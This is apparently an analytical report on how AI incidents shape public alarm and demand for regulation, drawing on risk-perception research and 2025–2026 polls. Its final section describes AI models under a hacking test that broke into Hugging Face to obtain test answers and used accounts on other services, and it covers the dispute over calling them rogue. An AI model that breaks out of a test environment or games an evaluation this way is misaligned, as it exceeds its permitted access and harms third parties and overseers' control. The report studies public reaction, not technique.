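A general tendency to see danger could inflate it too. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans from a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their views of AI risks. About 29% were in the most worried group, "Extreme Alarm". Groups that were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and similar hazards as bigger problems in their communities. Some people who fear AI may be fearful in general, and may want stricter rules on many things.

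If dread of AI affects support for restrictions only by making AI seem riskier, it should predict that support less well than perceived risk does. Multiplying the Italian correlation between dread and perceived risk by the American correlations between perceived risk and support gives 0.47 × 0.60 = 0.28 for slowing AI and 0.47 × 0.64 = 0.30 for bans. Dread would then account for only 8% or 9% of the differences in support between people. This is only a rough guide because the calculation mixes two countries and two definitions of AI.

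In a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, about 70% feared that AI would become uncontrollable, and 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the survey with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect survey answers, and a table gives the probability of each answer depending on the answers that point to it.

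In this model, 48% of people who most feared uncontrollable AI thought the European Union's planned rules were not strict enough, compared with about 15% of those who didn't fear it. But this fear had almost no influence on whether people wanted any legal requirements at all.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI explained 87.7% of the variation in views of the EU rules. This figure is hard to reconcile with their own probabilities, which imply that the fear explains only about 9% of the variation in whether people call the rules too lax. It is safer to conclude only that this fear was the best predictor of these views.

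Because 90% of people already support legal requirements, support could rise by at most 10 points after an incident. Pollsters would be more likely to detect a change if they asked how strict the rules should be.

### Scoring the three incidents

The table below scores each incident from 1 to 7. The scores with two decimal places are based on the Italian survey, and the whole numbers and halves are illustrative guesses.

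| Quality | Terrorist misuse | Rogue-agent incident | AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 6 | 4.39 | 4.73 |
| Unfamiliarity | 3.5 | 4.50 | 3.75 |
| Involuntariness | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Catastrophic potential | 6 | 4 | 4 |

This report uses the Italian scores for generative AI to rate the rogue agent. For the cyberattack, it uses the dread score for malware and sets unfamiliarity halfway between malware and generative AI, because the crime is familiar but the tool is newer.

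Terrorist misuse gets a 6 for dread, somewhat above the 5.3 that nuclear power received in Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey. It also gets a 6 for catastrophic potential, the same as nuclear power. Its unfamiliarity score is 3.5, on the assumption that people think they understand terrorist attacks fairly well, even if the use of a chatbot is new. The involuntariness score is the same for all three incidents because none of the victims chose the risk.

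An index of alarm is then a weighted average:

$$S = w_D D + w_U U + w_I I + w_C C$$

The letters $D$, $U$, $I$ and $C$ are the four scores in the order of the table, and the weights add up to 1. Three sets of weights give these results:

| Weights | Terrorist misuse | Rogue-agent incident | AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each quality | 5.38 | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| 70% for dread, 10% for each of the others | 5.75 | 4.52 | 4.69 |
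| None for unfamiliarity, a third for each of the others | 6.00 | 4.80 | 4.91 |

Terrorist misuse ranks first in all three cases, but the order of the other two changes. With equal weights, the rogue agent ranks second because it is less familiar than the cyberattack. The cyberattack moves into second place once dread has more than 42% of the total weight, if the other three qualities share the rest equally.

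Giving the index's components equal weight partly counts involuntariness and fatality twice, because the Italian dread score already includes both. That is a reason to weight unfamiliarity separately, but the evidence on perceived risk supports giving it very little weight. The best argument for a larger weight is signal value, which is probably higher for a stray agent's break-in than for another ransom attack. The index can't show which argument is right, and the gaps between the two incidents are small anyway, at most 0.17 points.

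Terrorism's lead is bigger but depends on guessed scores. If a terrorist attack scored 5 for dread and 4 for catastrophic potential, its equally weighted index would fall to 4.63, slightly below the rogue agent's and equal to the cyberattack's. Those scores are plausible because Americans in the 2018 survey rated the impact of terrorist attacks below that of cyberattacks.

A rogue agent could also rank first if people saw it as a sign that nobody can control AI. If its unfamiliarity rose to 6 and its catastrophic potential to 5.5, it would score 5.47 with equal weights, slightly above terrorist misuse. With 70% of the weight on dread, it would score only 4.82. To match terrorist misuse under that weighting, it would also need a dread score of about 5.7, far above the 4.39 that Italians gave generative AI.

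### What attribution changes

The index estimates how alarming an incident is, not how much people want done about AI. A simple way to include attribution is:

$$R = a(S - 1)$$

Here $R$ is demand for AI regulation, $S$ is the index of alarm and $a$ is how far people hold AI or its developer responsible, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Subtracting 1 means that an incident with the lowest possible alarm score creates no demand. The values of $a$ below are illustrative, based on the assumption that people mostly blame terrorists for a terrorist attack but divide the blame for a cyberattack more evenly between the criminals and the AI system.

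| | Terrorist misuse | Rogue-agent incident | AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to AI or its developer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Demand, equal weights | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Demand, 70% weight on dread | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Accounting for attribution moves the rogue agent from second or third place to first, and terrorist misuse from first to last. The order is then the same with equal weights as with a heavier weight on dread. Terrorist misuse would match the rogue agent only if its attribution rose to about 0.77 with equal weights, or 0.67 with the heavier weight on dread. It would need only about 0.4 to match the cyberattack, so the order of those two is much less certain.

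Facts about the incident could easily change these values. If investigators published conversations in which a chatbot had corrected the terrorists' recipe step by step, people might hold the developer largely responsible. If a shipping company had ignored warnings about its agent, people might blame the company more than the developer. People can also hold the terrorists fully responsible and still think the developer was negligent, so the three attackers' shares and the developers' shares need not add up to 1.

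The multiplication is an assumption too, because great horror might make up for weak attribution.

### Predictions that could fail

The scores lead to five predictions. Experiments can test them fairly by giving every participant the same account of the damage. Polls after real incidents are a weaker test, because the incidents differ in damage and news coverage.

1. **Terrorist misuse will cause the most dread.** An experiment would count against this if people dreaded a rogue-agent incident or an AI-enabled cyberattack at least as much. The scores give no firm prediction about which of those two is more alarming.

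2. **Rogue-agent incidents will create the most demand for stricter rules on AI developers.** The prediction fails if terrorist misuse creates as much demand even when the chatbot played only a small part. Polls that compare human misuse with autonomous AI, such as Quinnipiac's, offer a less direct test.

3. **After a terrorist attack, the AI system's contribution will affect demand for AI regulation more than the death toll will.** In the formula, tripling attribution from 0.3 to 0.9 triples demand, whereas raising catastrophic potential from 6 to 7 adds about 6% with equal weights. If demand rises with the number of deaths but hardly changes with the chatbot's role, dread matters more than attribution.

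4. **Adding AI to an ordinary cyberattack will barely change how alarming it seems.** The change from malware's unfamiliarity score to 3.75 adds only 0.19 points to the equally weighted index. A large increase in alarm would suggest that novelty matters more than the older surveys imply.

5. **Incidents will change how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want any rules.** A large rise in yes-or-no support, with little change in preferred strictness, would count against this. The test works only where support for some regulation is already high, as it was in Germany in 2023.

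## When terrorists use AI

The prediction that terrorist misuse of AI will cause the most dread rests on a guessed score of 6 out of 7. Experiments on terrorist attacks are a better basis for it, although none of them involved AI. They also measured fear more than political demands, and a frightened public might want more police or better hospitals rather than AI regulation.

### Why people dread terrorism

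A terrorist attack has most of the features that cause dread. It can kill many people at once, and the victims neither choose the risk nor have much chance to protect themselves. A plane crash has these features too, but according to Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), terrorism differs from other disasters because somebody intends the harm and nobody can sound an "all clear" afterwards. After a dam bursts, the water drains away and engineers can inspect other dams, whereas after a bombing, people may suspect that the same group is already planning another.

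Terrorism is also hard to forecast. *Terrorism as Hazard* (Slovic, 2002) called it a new species of trouble, because models of terrorists' minds are too crude to predict where, when and how the next attacks will come. Engineers can use records of broken valves to estimate next year's breakages, but terrorists can study a city's defences and choose something else to attack. The paper therefore considers it suitable to use vulnerability analysis, which looks for weak points that an attacker could exploit.

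People can dread an attack without thinking it likely. Respondents to a telephone survey of 1,503 Canadians rated terrorism as a lower threat than other hazards, but also as more uncertain and less controllable. Respondents to the 2018 American survey likewise rated terrorist attacks below cyberattacks for both likelihood and impact. These ratings were of terrorism in general, though, and people who rarely think about it may react very differently to news of an attack.

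For *Responses to terrorism scenarios* (2006), Clinton Jenkin, a doctoral student in psychology, first identified four features of terrorist events that stood out to undergraduates: the type of weapon, the number of victims, the type of target and the level of disruption. Jenkin then varied these features in written accounts of real and imagined events. The weapon affected some responses by itself and others only in combination with the target. Its effect also depended on whether an attack had happened or was only threatened.

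The results of the last of the five studies fit the psychometric paradigm poorly. Jenkin asked the students to evaluate each scenario, but their evaluations were unrelated to their responses once the analysis controlled for the event's features and the students' characteristics. If people's alarm at a weapon depends on how they rate it, the ratings should have helped to explain the responses. Noisy ratings might have hidden the connection, and the undergraduates may not have differed much in what they found horrifying. Still, the result suggests that the features of an attack can predict reactions at least as well as a questionnaire about dread.

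### What a biological attack adds

An explosion is visible and over in seconds, and survivors usually know whether it hurt them. In a biological attack, people can't see what is harming them and may feel well for days. Someone who passed through a station that was attacked may not know whether they have been infected, and a cough could come from the attack or from a cold. The harm is therefore unobservable, delayed and poorly understood by the people exposed. These are three of the main things that make a risk unfamiliar.

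*Factors Affecting the Amplification or Attenuation of Public Worry and Dread* (Rodriguez and Lee, 2010) adds that these diseases can resemble ordinary illnesses, so doctors may lose valuable time before they identify the cause. Until then, nobody may know why people are dying.

Rodriguez and Lee also surveyed Americans by post about bioterrorism and received 363 completed questionnaires. Worry was related to how closely people followed news on the subject and how ready they thought the government was. Views of government readiness also predicted dread, but this result is harder to interpret because the dread score averaged answers to nine statements, several of which were about how well the government had prepared. Only about one in five recipients returned the questionnaire, and two thirds of those who did were men.

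Terrorist misuse scored 3.5 for unfamiliarity in the illustrative index of alarm, but a biological attack might deserve 5.5. With equal weights, the higher score would raise the index from 5.38 to 5.88. The older research on perceived risk suggests that unfamiliarity should have no weight, in which case the index would not change. Experiments that compare diseases with explosions can help decide between these two weightings.

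### Accidents and attacks

William Burns, a risk researcher, and Paul Slovic ran one such experiment with students at a university in San Diego County. They wrote 16 news stories about an event at a local theme park and randomly assigned the students to different versions. The event was terrorism in some stories and an accident or ordinary crime in others. It involved either an explosion or an infectious disease, and killed 0, 15 or 495 people. In one version, a suicide bomber killed 495 tourists. In another, terrorists exposed government officials to anthrax, but nobody had died.

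The stories also varied the victims, the motive, whether a terrorist had died in the attack and whether negligence had contributed to an accident. According to *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, the students' responses depended most on whether the event was terrorism and whether it involved disease or an explosion. Suicide or negligence had the next largest effect, followed by motive and victims. The number of deaths made little difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

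In *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights* (Slovic, 2016), students who read about terrorism felt more at risk, less able to protect themselves and more inclined to avoid public places than those who read about other events. Reading about anthrax rather than a bomb had the same effects. Reading about terrorism reduced trust in police and firefighters but increased trust in government officials. Anthrax led to less trust in both groups than a bomb did.

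These results support the high dread score for terrorist misuse and give unfamiliarity a larger role than the surveys of standing hazards did. They also fit the prediction that the death toll would matter less than other facts about an attack. But a student who reads that 15 people died has little to compare the number with, and may react much as they would to 495 deaths. The students answered questions about their own safety and behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether terrorism makes people want more regulation.

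In *The Diffusion of Fear*, Burns and Slovic (2008) used some of the survey results in a computer simulation to estimate how long the fear would last. In each case, an event at the theme park in a city of one million adults endangered 1,000 people and killed 500. News reports and conversations made residents concerned and then fearful, while reassurance from officials, churches and other groups moved fearful residents back to being concerned.

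| Event | Risk signal, from 0 to 1 | Length of investigation | Fearful after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1.0 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bomb attack | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
| Accidental propane explosion | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

The risk signal is similar to signal value, but also covers present danger. Fear peaked at about the same level after the anthrax and bomb attacks, and was much lower after the accident. But after two months, the bomb had left only slightly more people afraid than the accident. Anthrax had left many more people afraid than the bomb, which Burns and Slovic attribute mainly to the longer investigation.

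The simulation is better at showing how fear could spread than at proving that it would. Burns and Slovic chose the risk signals from survey results and conversations with emergency workers, and used their own judgment for many other inputs. In their model, the effort put into an investigation grows in proportion to

$$0.10\,C + 0.85\,R + 0.05\,F$$

where $C$ is the impact of the casualties, $R$ is the risk signal and $F$ is the impact of public fear. If all three run from 0 to 1, an anthrax attack that kills nobody and has not yet frightened anyone scores 0.85. A propane explosion with the highest possible casualties and fear scores only about 0.41. More investigation then leads to more news coverage and more fear. The model therefore assumes from the start that the kind of event matters far more than the number of deaths.

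Burns and Slovic noted that the same share of Americans, 44%, described themselves as very or somewhat afraid in a national survey two months after the September 11 attacks. This match is weak support because the survey concerned a different kind of attack and may have measured fear differently.

Reassurance also had a large effect in the simulation. When the community took an average of five days to respond to the anthrax attack, 62% of residents were still afraid after two months, compared with 20% when it took one day. An experiment described by Slovic, which followed a national online panel for six months, gives some support for this. Some participants read a message that warned them they might hear alarming claims about terrorism and gave them reasons for confidence. They were later less afraid after a simulated attack on an airliner, and also after the Boston Marathon bombings, which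 happened during the study. The same attack could therefore cause quite different levels of alarm in a well-prepared city and a badly prepared one.

### When nobody knows the cause

Intent may matter less than uncertainty in a disease outbreak. In *Flu, Risks, and Videotape*, Rosoff, John and Prager (2012) showed 600 people a series of invented local news reports covering 15 days of a worsening flu epidemic. Half lived around Washington, DC, and half around Los Angeles, and the epidemic was either in their own area or on the opposite coast. In the reports, the virus came from terrorists, an accident at a medical laboratory, or an unknown source.

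Fear, perceived risk and plans to avoid other people all increased as the epidemic grew, and they increased faster among those who lived near it. As it escalated, people saw a flu of unknown origin as riskier than one released by terrorists or caused by an accident, and they were more likely to plan to avoid others when the origin was unknown.

The public reaction to terrorist misuse of AI is hard to forecast, because a biological attack might cause the most fear in its first days, when people don't know that it is an attack and have no reason to connect it with AI. By the time investigators discovered that the attackers had used a chatbot, the public might have calmed down or turned to other news. In Burns and Slovic's simulation, the anthrax investigation was still using about half of the available resources after two months, but television coverage had fallen below 5% of its maximum. News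 of the chatbot's role could restart the coverage.

### Vivid outcomes and small chances

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome arouses intense feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and largely disregard its probability. After a terrorist attack, they may want nearly as much done to prevent another one when it is unlikely as when it is likely.

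*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes two experiments that illustrate the effect. In one, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, so people would pay only 1.43 times as much to avoid a risk 99 times as great. When the shock was replaced with a $20 penalty, they would pay about 18 times as much to avoid the larger risk.

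Emotion may not explain all of that difference. Anyone can work out that a 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, but a shock has no obvious price. The second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the type of harm the same. Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students at Harvard how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, while others read a gruesome description of the disease. These were the average answers:

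| Chance of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

Students given the plain description were willing to pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as great, while those given the gruesome one were willing to pay only 18% more. Nearly all of the gruesome description's effect was on the smaller risk, for which it more than tripled the average payment. The groups were small (19 and 15 students for the smaller risk), but an earlier version of the study at the University of Chicago produced the same pattern.

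Outrage may work similarly. Peter Sandman and colleagues found that people responded equally strongly to a cancer risk from nuclear waste whether it was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The probability did affect their response to radon, a natural gas that can collect in basements. Sunstein and Zeckhauser suggest that people feel more outrage about risks that others create. A public that blamed an AI developer for a biological attack might therefore care even less about the odds of another attack.

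Terrorism seems especially likely to provoke probability neglect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report that people offered to pay more for flight insurance against deaths from terrorism than for insurance against deaths from any cause, even though the second policy covers terrorism too, probably because the word "terrorism" brings a clearer picture to mind. According to Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), terrorists appear to understand probability neglect, because they produce fear out of proportion to the harm they are likely to do. The 2001 anthrax letters, for example, killed five people but led to a huge effort to prepare for biological attacks.

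Sunstein concluded that when a bad outcome is easy to picture and arouses strong emotions, people will ask government to act even if the outcome probably won't happen again. For AI, this suggests that the public may favour measures presented as removing a danger completely. Suppose that one rule would cut the yearly chance of an attack planned with a chatbot from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and another would ban chatbots from answering any question about dangerous germs. Supporters of the first rule would have to justify the remaining risk to people who were still picturing the last attack.

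Sunstein acknowledged that large differences in probability often matter to people, though less than standard theory predicts, and that people pay more attention to probability when they can see what precautions cost. One study found that frequent flyers would give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. People who rely on chatbots at work might similarly resist a broad ban. The arsenic and shock experiments also measured what people would pay to protect themselves, which is only indirect evidence of what they would ask government to do.

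Probability neglect may weaken the effect of signal value. If people pay little attention to probability once they are frightened, believing that another attack is more likely may add little to their demands for regulation. In that case, signal value may matter more after a stray AI agent's quiet break-in than after a massacre.

### Whom the public would want to restrain

None of this determines what people would want restrained after an attack with a germ. They could ask for action against terrorists, tighter control of the laboratories and suppliers that handle dangerous materials, or rules on the AI developer. They could also blame the government for being unprepared. In Rodriguez and Lee's survey, 69% disagreed that the federal government was well prepared to protect the nation from bioterrorism, and nearly 73% disagreed that state and local governments were.

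The attackers are the most obvious target for blame. When investigators can name a group, as they could after the sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, people have someone to punish, and anger tends to make them want to punish more. Research after the September 11 attacks found that people who saw the nation as threatened were clearly more likely to support stronger security policies. Those policies dealt more with intelligence, borders and policing than with any product the attackers had used.

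Laboratories and suppliers are more directly connected to a biological attack than a chatbot is. Investigators may be able to trace a sample to a laboratory, or equipment to the company that sold it. A chatbot supplies only information, and its developer can argue that the same information was available in a library. People would hold the developer responsible only if they believed that the attackers would probably have failed without the chatbot.

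Several things have to happen before the public could reach that conclusion. Suppose there is an 80% chance that investigators show an outbreak was deliberate. If they do, there is a 70% chance that they identify the attackers, then a 60% chance that they recover the attackers' conversations with a chatbot, and finally a 50% chance that the conversations convince most people that the help mattered. The chance of all four is

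$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \approx 0.17$$

For a bombing, the first step is almost certain and the second is easier. If their chances were 100% and 95%, and the other two stayed the same, the overall chance would be about 29%. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the overall chance falls when several steps are each somewhat uncertain.

The third step could fail because a company may not have kept the conversations or may be reluctant to disclose them. If the attackers ran a freely available model on their own computer, there would be no company records to search. At the last step, experts would probably argue publicly about how much the chatbot had contributed, which would give many people a reason to suspend judgment.

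A biological attack might therefore be more alarming than a bombing and still produce less demand for AI regulation. The earlier formula put demand after terrorist misuse at 1.3, with a 0.3 share of responsibility for AI or its developer. With the same share, the biological attack's higher index would raise demand to 1.5. But if the share fell to 0.2 because the chatbot's role was in doubt, demand would be only 1.0. A fall to 0.27 would be enough to cancel out the extra alarm.

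The argument is weaker if people don't divide blame this way. After a horrifying attack, many might support every proposed measure, including stricter rules for AI, without deciding how much each would have helped.

### Attackers who had used chatbots

Real cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much the public's view could depend on what a chatbot had done. On January 1, 2025, a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself inside it before the explosion. Several bystanders had minor injuries. Within a week, police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

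Police quickly identified the man and found his conversations with the AI, so attribution was easy in one sense. But OpenAI's reply addressed the last step in attribution, whether the AI's help had mattered. The case is also a poor guide to mass terrorism, because the driver was the only person who died and the FBI described the event as an apparent suicide.

Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the attacker because of its violent content, but did not tell the police. Much of the criticism after the shooting was about this failure to warn them. This makes the shooting a poor example of terrorist misuse, but it shows that a developer can be blamed for what it knew, even if its product contributed nothing to the attack.

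No poll appears to have isolated the effect of either case on demand for AI regulation. Pollsters would need to ask the same questions before and after an attack, and ask separately about policing, dangerous materials and AI developers. They would also need to distinguish rules on what chatbots may say from a duty to report dangerous users, since someone angry about Tumbler Ridge might want only the duty to report.

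## When an AI agent acts without permission

An AI agent that breaks into a company's network may steal little and hurt nobody. Research on risk perception still predicts a strong public reaction, because no human intended the attack, people lost control of the agent, such events are new, and people see each one as a sign that worse may follow. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a useful test of this prediction because the damage was limited and pollsters had asked Americans about AI only a few weeks earlier.

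### Why minor damage could cause alarm

People may see a break-in by an AI agent acting without permission as less serious than the same break-in by a gang, because no human intended it. But with no gang to blame, they are likely to blame mostly AI and its developer. Any doubt about who is responsible should produce more fear than anger.

Loss of control should add to dread. The event's newness should raise its signal value, because people have little idea how often AI agents escape.

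The illustrative formula suggests that the damage might have little effect on demand for AI regulation. A rogue-agent incident scored 4 out of 7 for catastrophic potential. If people saw less danger and that score fell to 2, the equally weighted index of alarm would drop from 4.72 to 4.22 and demand for regulation from 3.4 to 2.9, still well above the 1.8 for an AI-enabled cyberattack and the 1.3 for terrorist misuse. This result depends heavily on the guess that people hold AI or its developer 90% responsible.

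Many people would also be surprised. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 41.5% of Americans surveyed at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do." News of an agent attacking a company on its own contradicts that belief. Some of these people might change their minds about AI, but others might assume a human gave the order and blame that person.

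### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an unusually automated cyberattack had hit its systems over a weekend. Booth reports that the company went to the police before it knew who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking skills, and they had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

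The immediate consequences were limited. The models got test solutions from a Hugging Face database. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI had found no evidence of wider harm to those services. Hugging Face published a much fuller account in late July, which a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared to a "sci-fi novel". In August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside assessment of how the models had behaved.

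The public learned of the incident partly because OpenAI chose to disclose its role. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A small break-in that a company keeps quiet will produce no public demand for regulation, however alarming its details.

The incident also led to many official inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general. Four states (Alabama, California, Florida and Montana) also opened their own. The inquiries show that officials took the incident seriously, but officials may investigate a break-in that most voters have never heard of.

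People who did follow the story heard that the event was new and that more would come. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it expected such attacks to become more common. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). By September, another CBS headline quoted experts' warning that the hack was "just the beginning". Booth's article pointed out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. If signal value matters as much as the theory implies, this coverage should have alarmed people despite the limited damage.

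### What focus groups thought

The clearest evidence that it could comes from focus groups run by the research firm Engagious. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages persuade them.

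The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect. Risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

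Most of them had not heard of the incident before the session. This is the most useful finding for interpreting polls, because it suggests an incident can alarm people who learn about it and still have little effect on national opinion. It also means that the difference between July and August was that the researchers told people about the incident in August. The July results don't show opinion before the incident, since OpenAI had disclosed its role a week before those sessions.

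The incident probably made the argument more persuasive, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and focus groups are too small and selective to represent the public. Engagious also revised the script between the two rounds to make it more persuasive, because it was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. The August script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had worked badly, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would have to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in whether they mentioned the incident.

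Participants compared the incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. This fits the idea that familiar symbols strengthen alarm, but the evidence is weaker because the script had already mentioned Hollywood.

People already supported regulation before their concern grew. The July participants backed six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. After hearing about both present problems and future risks, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. An incident could therefore make people more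 afraid of AI without making them more confident that regulation would work.

### Polls before and after

The Economist and the polling company YouGov happened to ask the same two questions shortly before and after the disclosure. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,604 adult citizens from May 29 to June 1, and a different sample of 1,559 from July 25 to 27. The party figures in the table are the shares who said AI was advancing too quickly.

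| Answer | May 29–June 1 | July 25–27 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 65% | 63% |
| About the right pace | 22% | 24% |
| Too slowly | 1% | 2% |
| Democrats | 71% | 68% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 66% | 56% |
| Trust AI to make ethical decisions | 7% | 11% |
| Don't trust AI to make ethical decisions | 75% | 73% |

Concern about the speed of AI did not rise. The margins of error were 3.5 points in the first poll and 3.3 in the second, so the margin for the change between them is

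$$\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 4.8$$

The measured fall of 2 points is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A large national shift towards concern is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

The share of people who trusted AI to make ethical decisions rose by 4 points, whereas the theory predicts a fall. The margin of error is smaller for percentages this low, at about 3 points for the change, so chance alone would not usually produce such a rise. The share of Republicans who said AI was advancing too quickly also fell, by 10 points. If Republicans made up about a third of each sample, the margin for that change is around 8 points. But one or two unusual results are likely with this many comparisons, so these changes are weak evidence that the break-in reassured anyone.

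Changing how a poll asks a question can shift its results more than the Hugging Face incident appears to have. In a YouGov poll from May 9 to 11, 71% said AI development was moving too fast, compared with 65% three weeks later. The first poll's answers add up to 100% with no "don't know" responses, so people with no opinion may have had to choose a side. The difference was larger for trust in AI to make ethical decisions. In early April, when YouGov offered a range of answers, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount. Two months later, when it offered only "yes", "no" and "not sure", 7% said yes. Comparing polls that used different questions could easily suggest a false effect of the incident or hide a real one.

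Even with identical questions, the July poll came early. It started four days after OpenAI's disclosure and finished before Hugging Face's fuller report. Suppose a quarter of Americans had heard about the incident by then. Since 65% had already said that AI was advancing too quickly, the news could add to that figure only by persuading people among the other 35%. If a quarter of that group had heard and a third of those who heard changed their minds, the national figure would rise by only about 3 points:

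$$0.35 \times 0.25 \times 0.33 \approx 0.03$$

The polls could have missed a rise that small. So the incident may have strongly affected the people who knew about it, as the focus groups suggest, but barely changed the national average.

The questions were also about the pace and ethics of AI, not regulation. Someone who thinks OpenAI was careless may want the company fined and still be happy with the pace of AI development. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the incident from the effects of everything else that happened between the two polls. Another news story might have reassured people and cancelled out the worry this one caused.

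### Could a larger survey show more?

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University, surveyed 5,154 American adults between July 5 and August 1, before and after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. According to the university's report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. These figures combine interviews from before and after the disclosure, so they do not show whether the news changed anyone's mind.

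The researchers could split the responses at July 21 if they kept the date of each interview, as online surveys normally do. If the interviews were spread evenly over the four weeks, about 2,900 people answered before that date and 2,200 on or after it. Comparing groups this large could detect a change of about 3 points in support for strict regulation, though weighting the data would raise that threshold somewhat. This would be a better test than the YouGov comparison because its question is about regulation and the interviews are closer together in time.

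The two groups might still differ for other reasons. The survey used volunteers from an online panel and set quotas for age, race and other characteristics, so if young men were hard to find, for example, more of them might have answered in the last week. Analysts would need to weight each group separately, then check whether opinions were already changing before July 21.

The project also found that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. This rise is hard to attribute to the Hugging Face incident, even though anger may go with blaming a company. The increase took place over more than a year and a half, and many of the angry respondents answered before OpenAI had disclosed anything.

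Interviewing the same people twice would avoid most of the problems with comparing different samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) finished a survey of 1,320 adults on July 19, two days before the disclosure, and had interviewed 1,241 of them earlier in the year. Asking them the same questions again would show how many changed their minds. Also asking whether they had heard of the incident would show whether people who had heard of it changed more than the rest, although people who follow AI news may also respond differently to other events.

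Any large increase in demand for regulation would also start from a high level. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Only 40% chose "extremely", so intensity had more room to rise than overall support did. That fits the prediction that incidents will affect how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want rules at all.

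### The dispute over "rogue"

Much of the news coverage said that OpenAI's models "went rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the claim to OpenAI, but the company's July 21 statement doesn't contain the word "rogue". It described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

Nguyen and colleagues object that calling agents rogue, autonomous or misaligned hides the decisions of the people responsible. They see the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. According to their timeline, OpenAI staff noticed warning signs on May 26 but did not shut the test down. After a more serious alert in early July, OpenAI took some precautions and resumed the test on July 7. The Hugging Face breach began three days later. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who concentrate on why the models misbehaved may end up building OpenAI's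 defence for it. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) makes the related criticism that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

Others think the loss of control was real. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the AI carried out the hack by itself, as far as anyone could tell. He considered it the most autonomous hacking yet seen from a language model. The technology newsletter Platformer called it the first publicly known case of an AI agent system designing and successfully carrying out such an attack.

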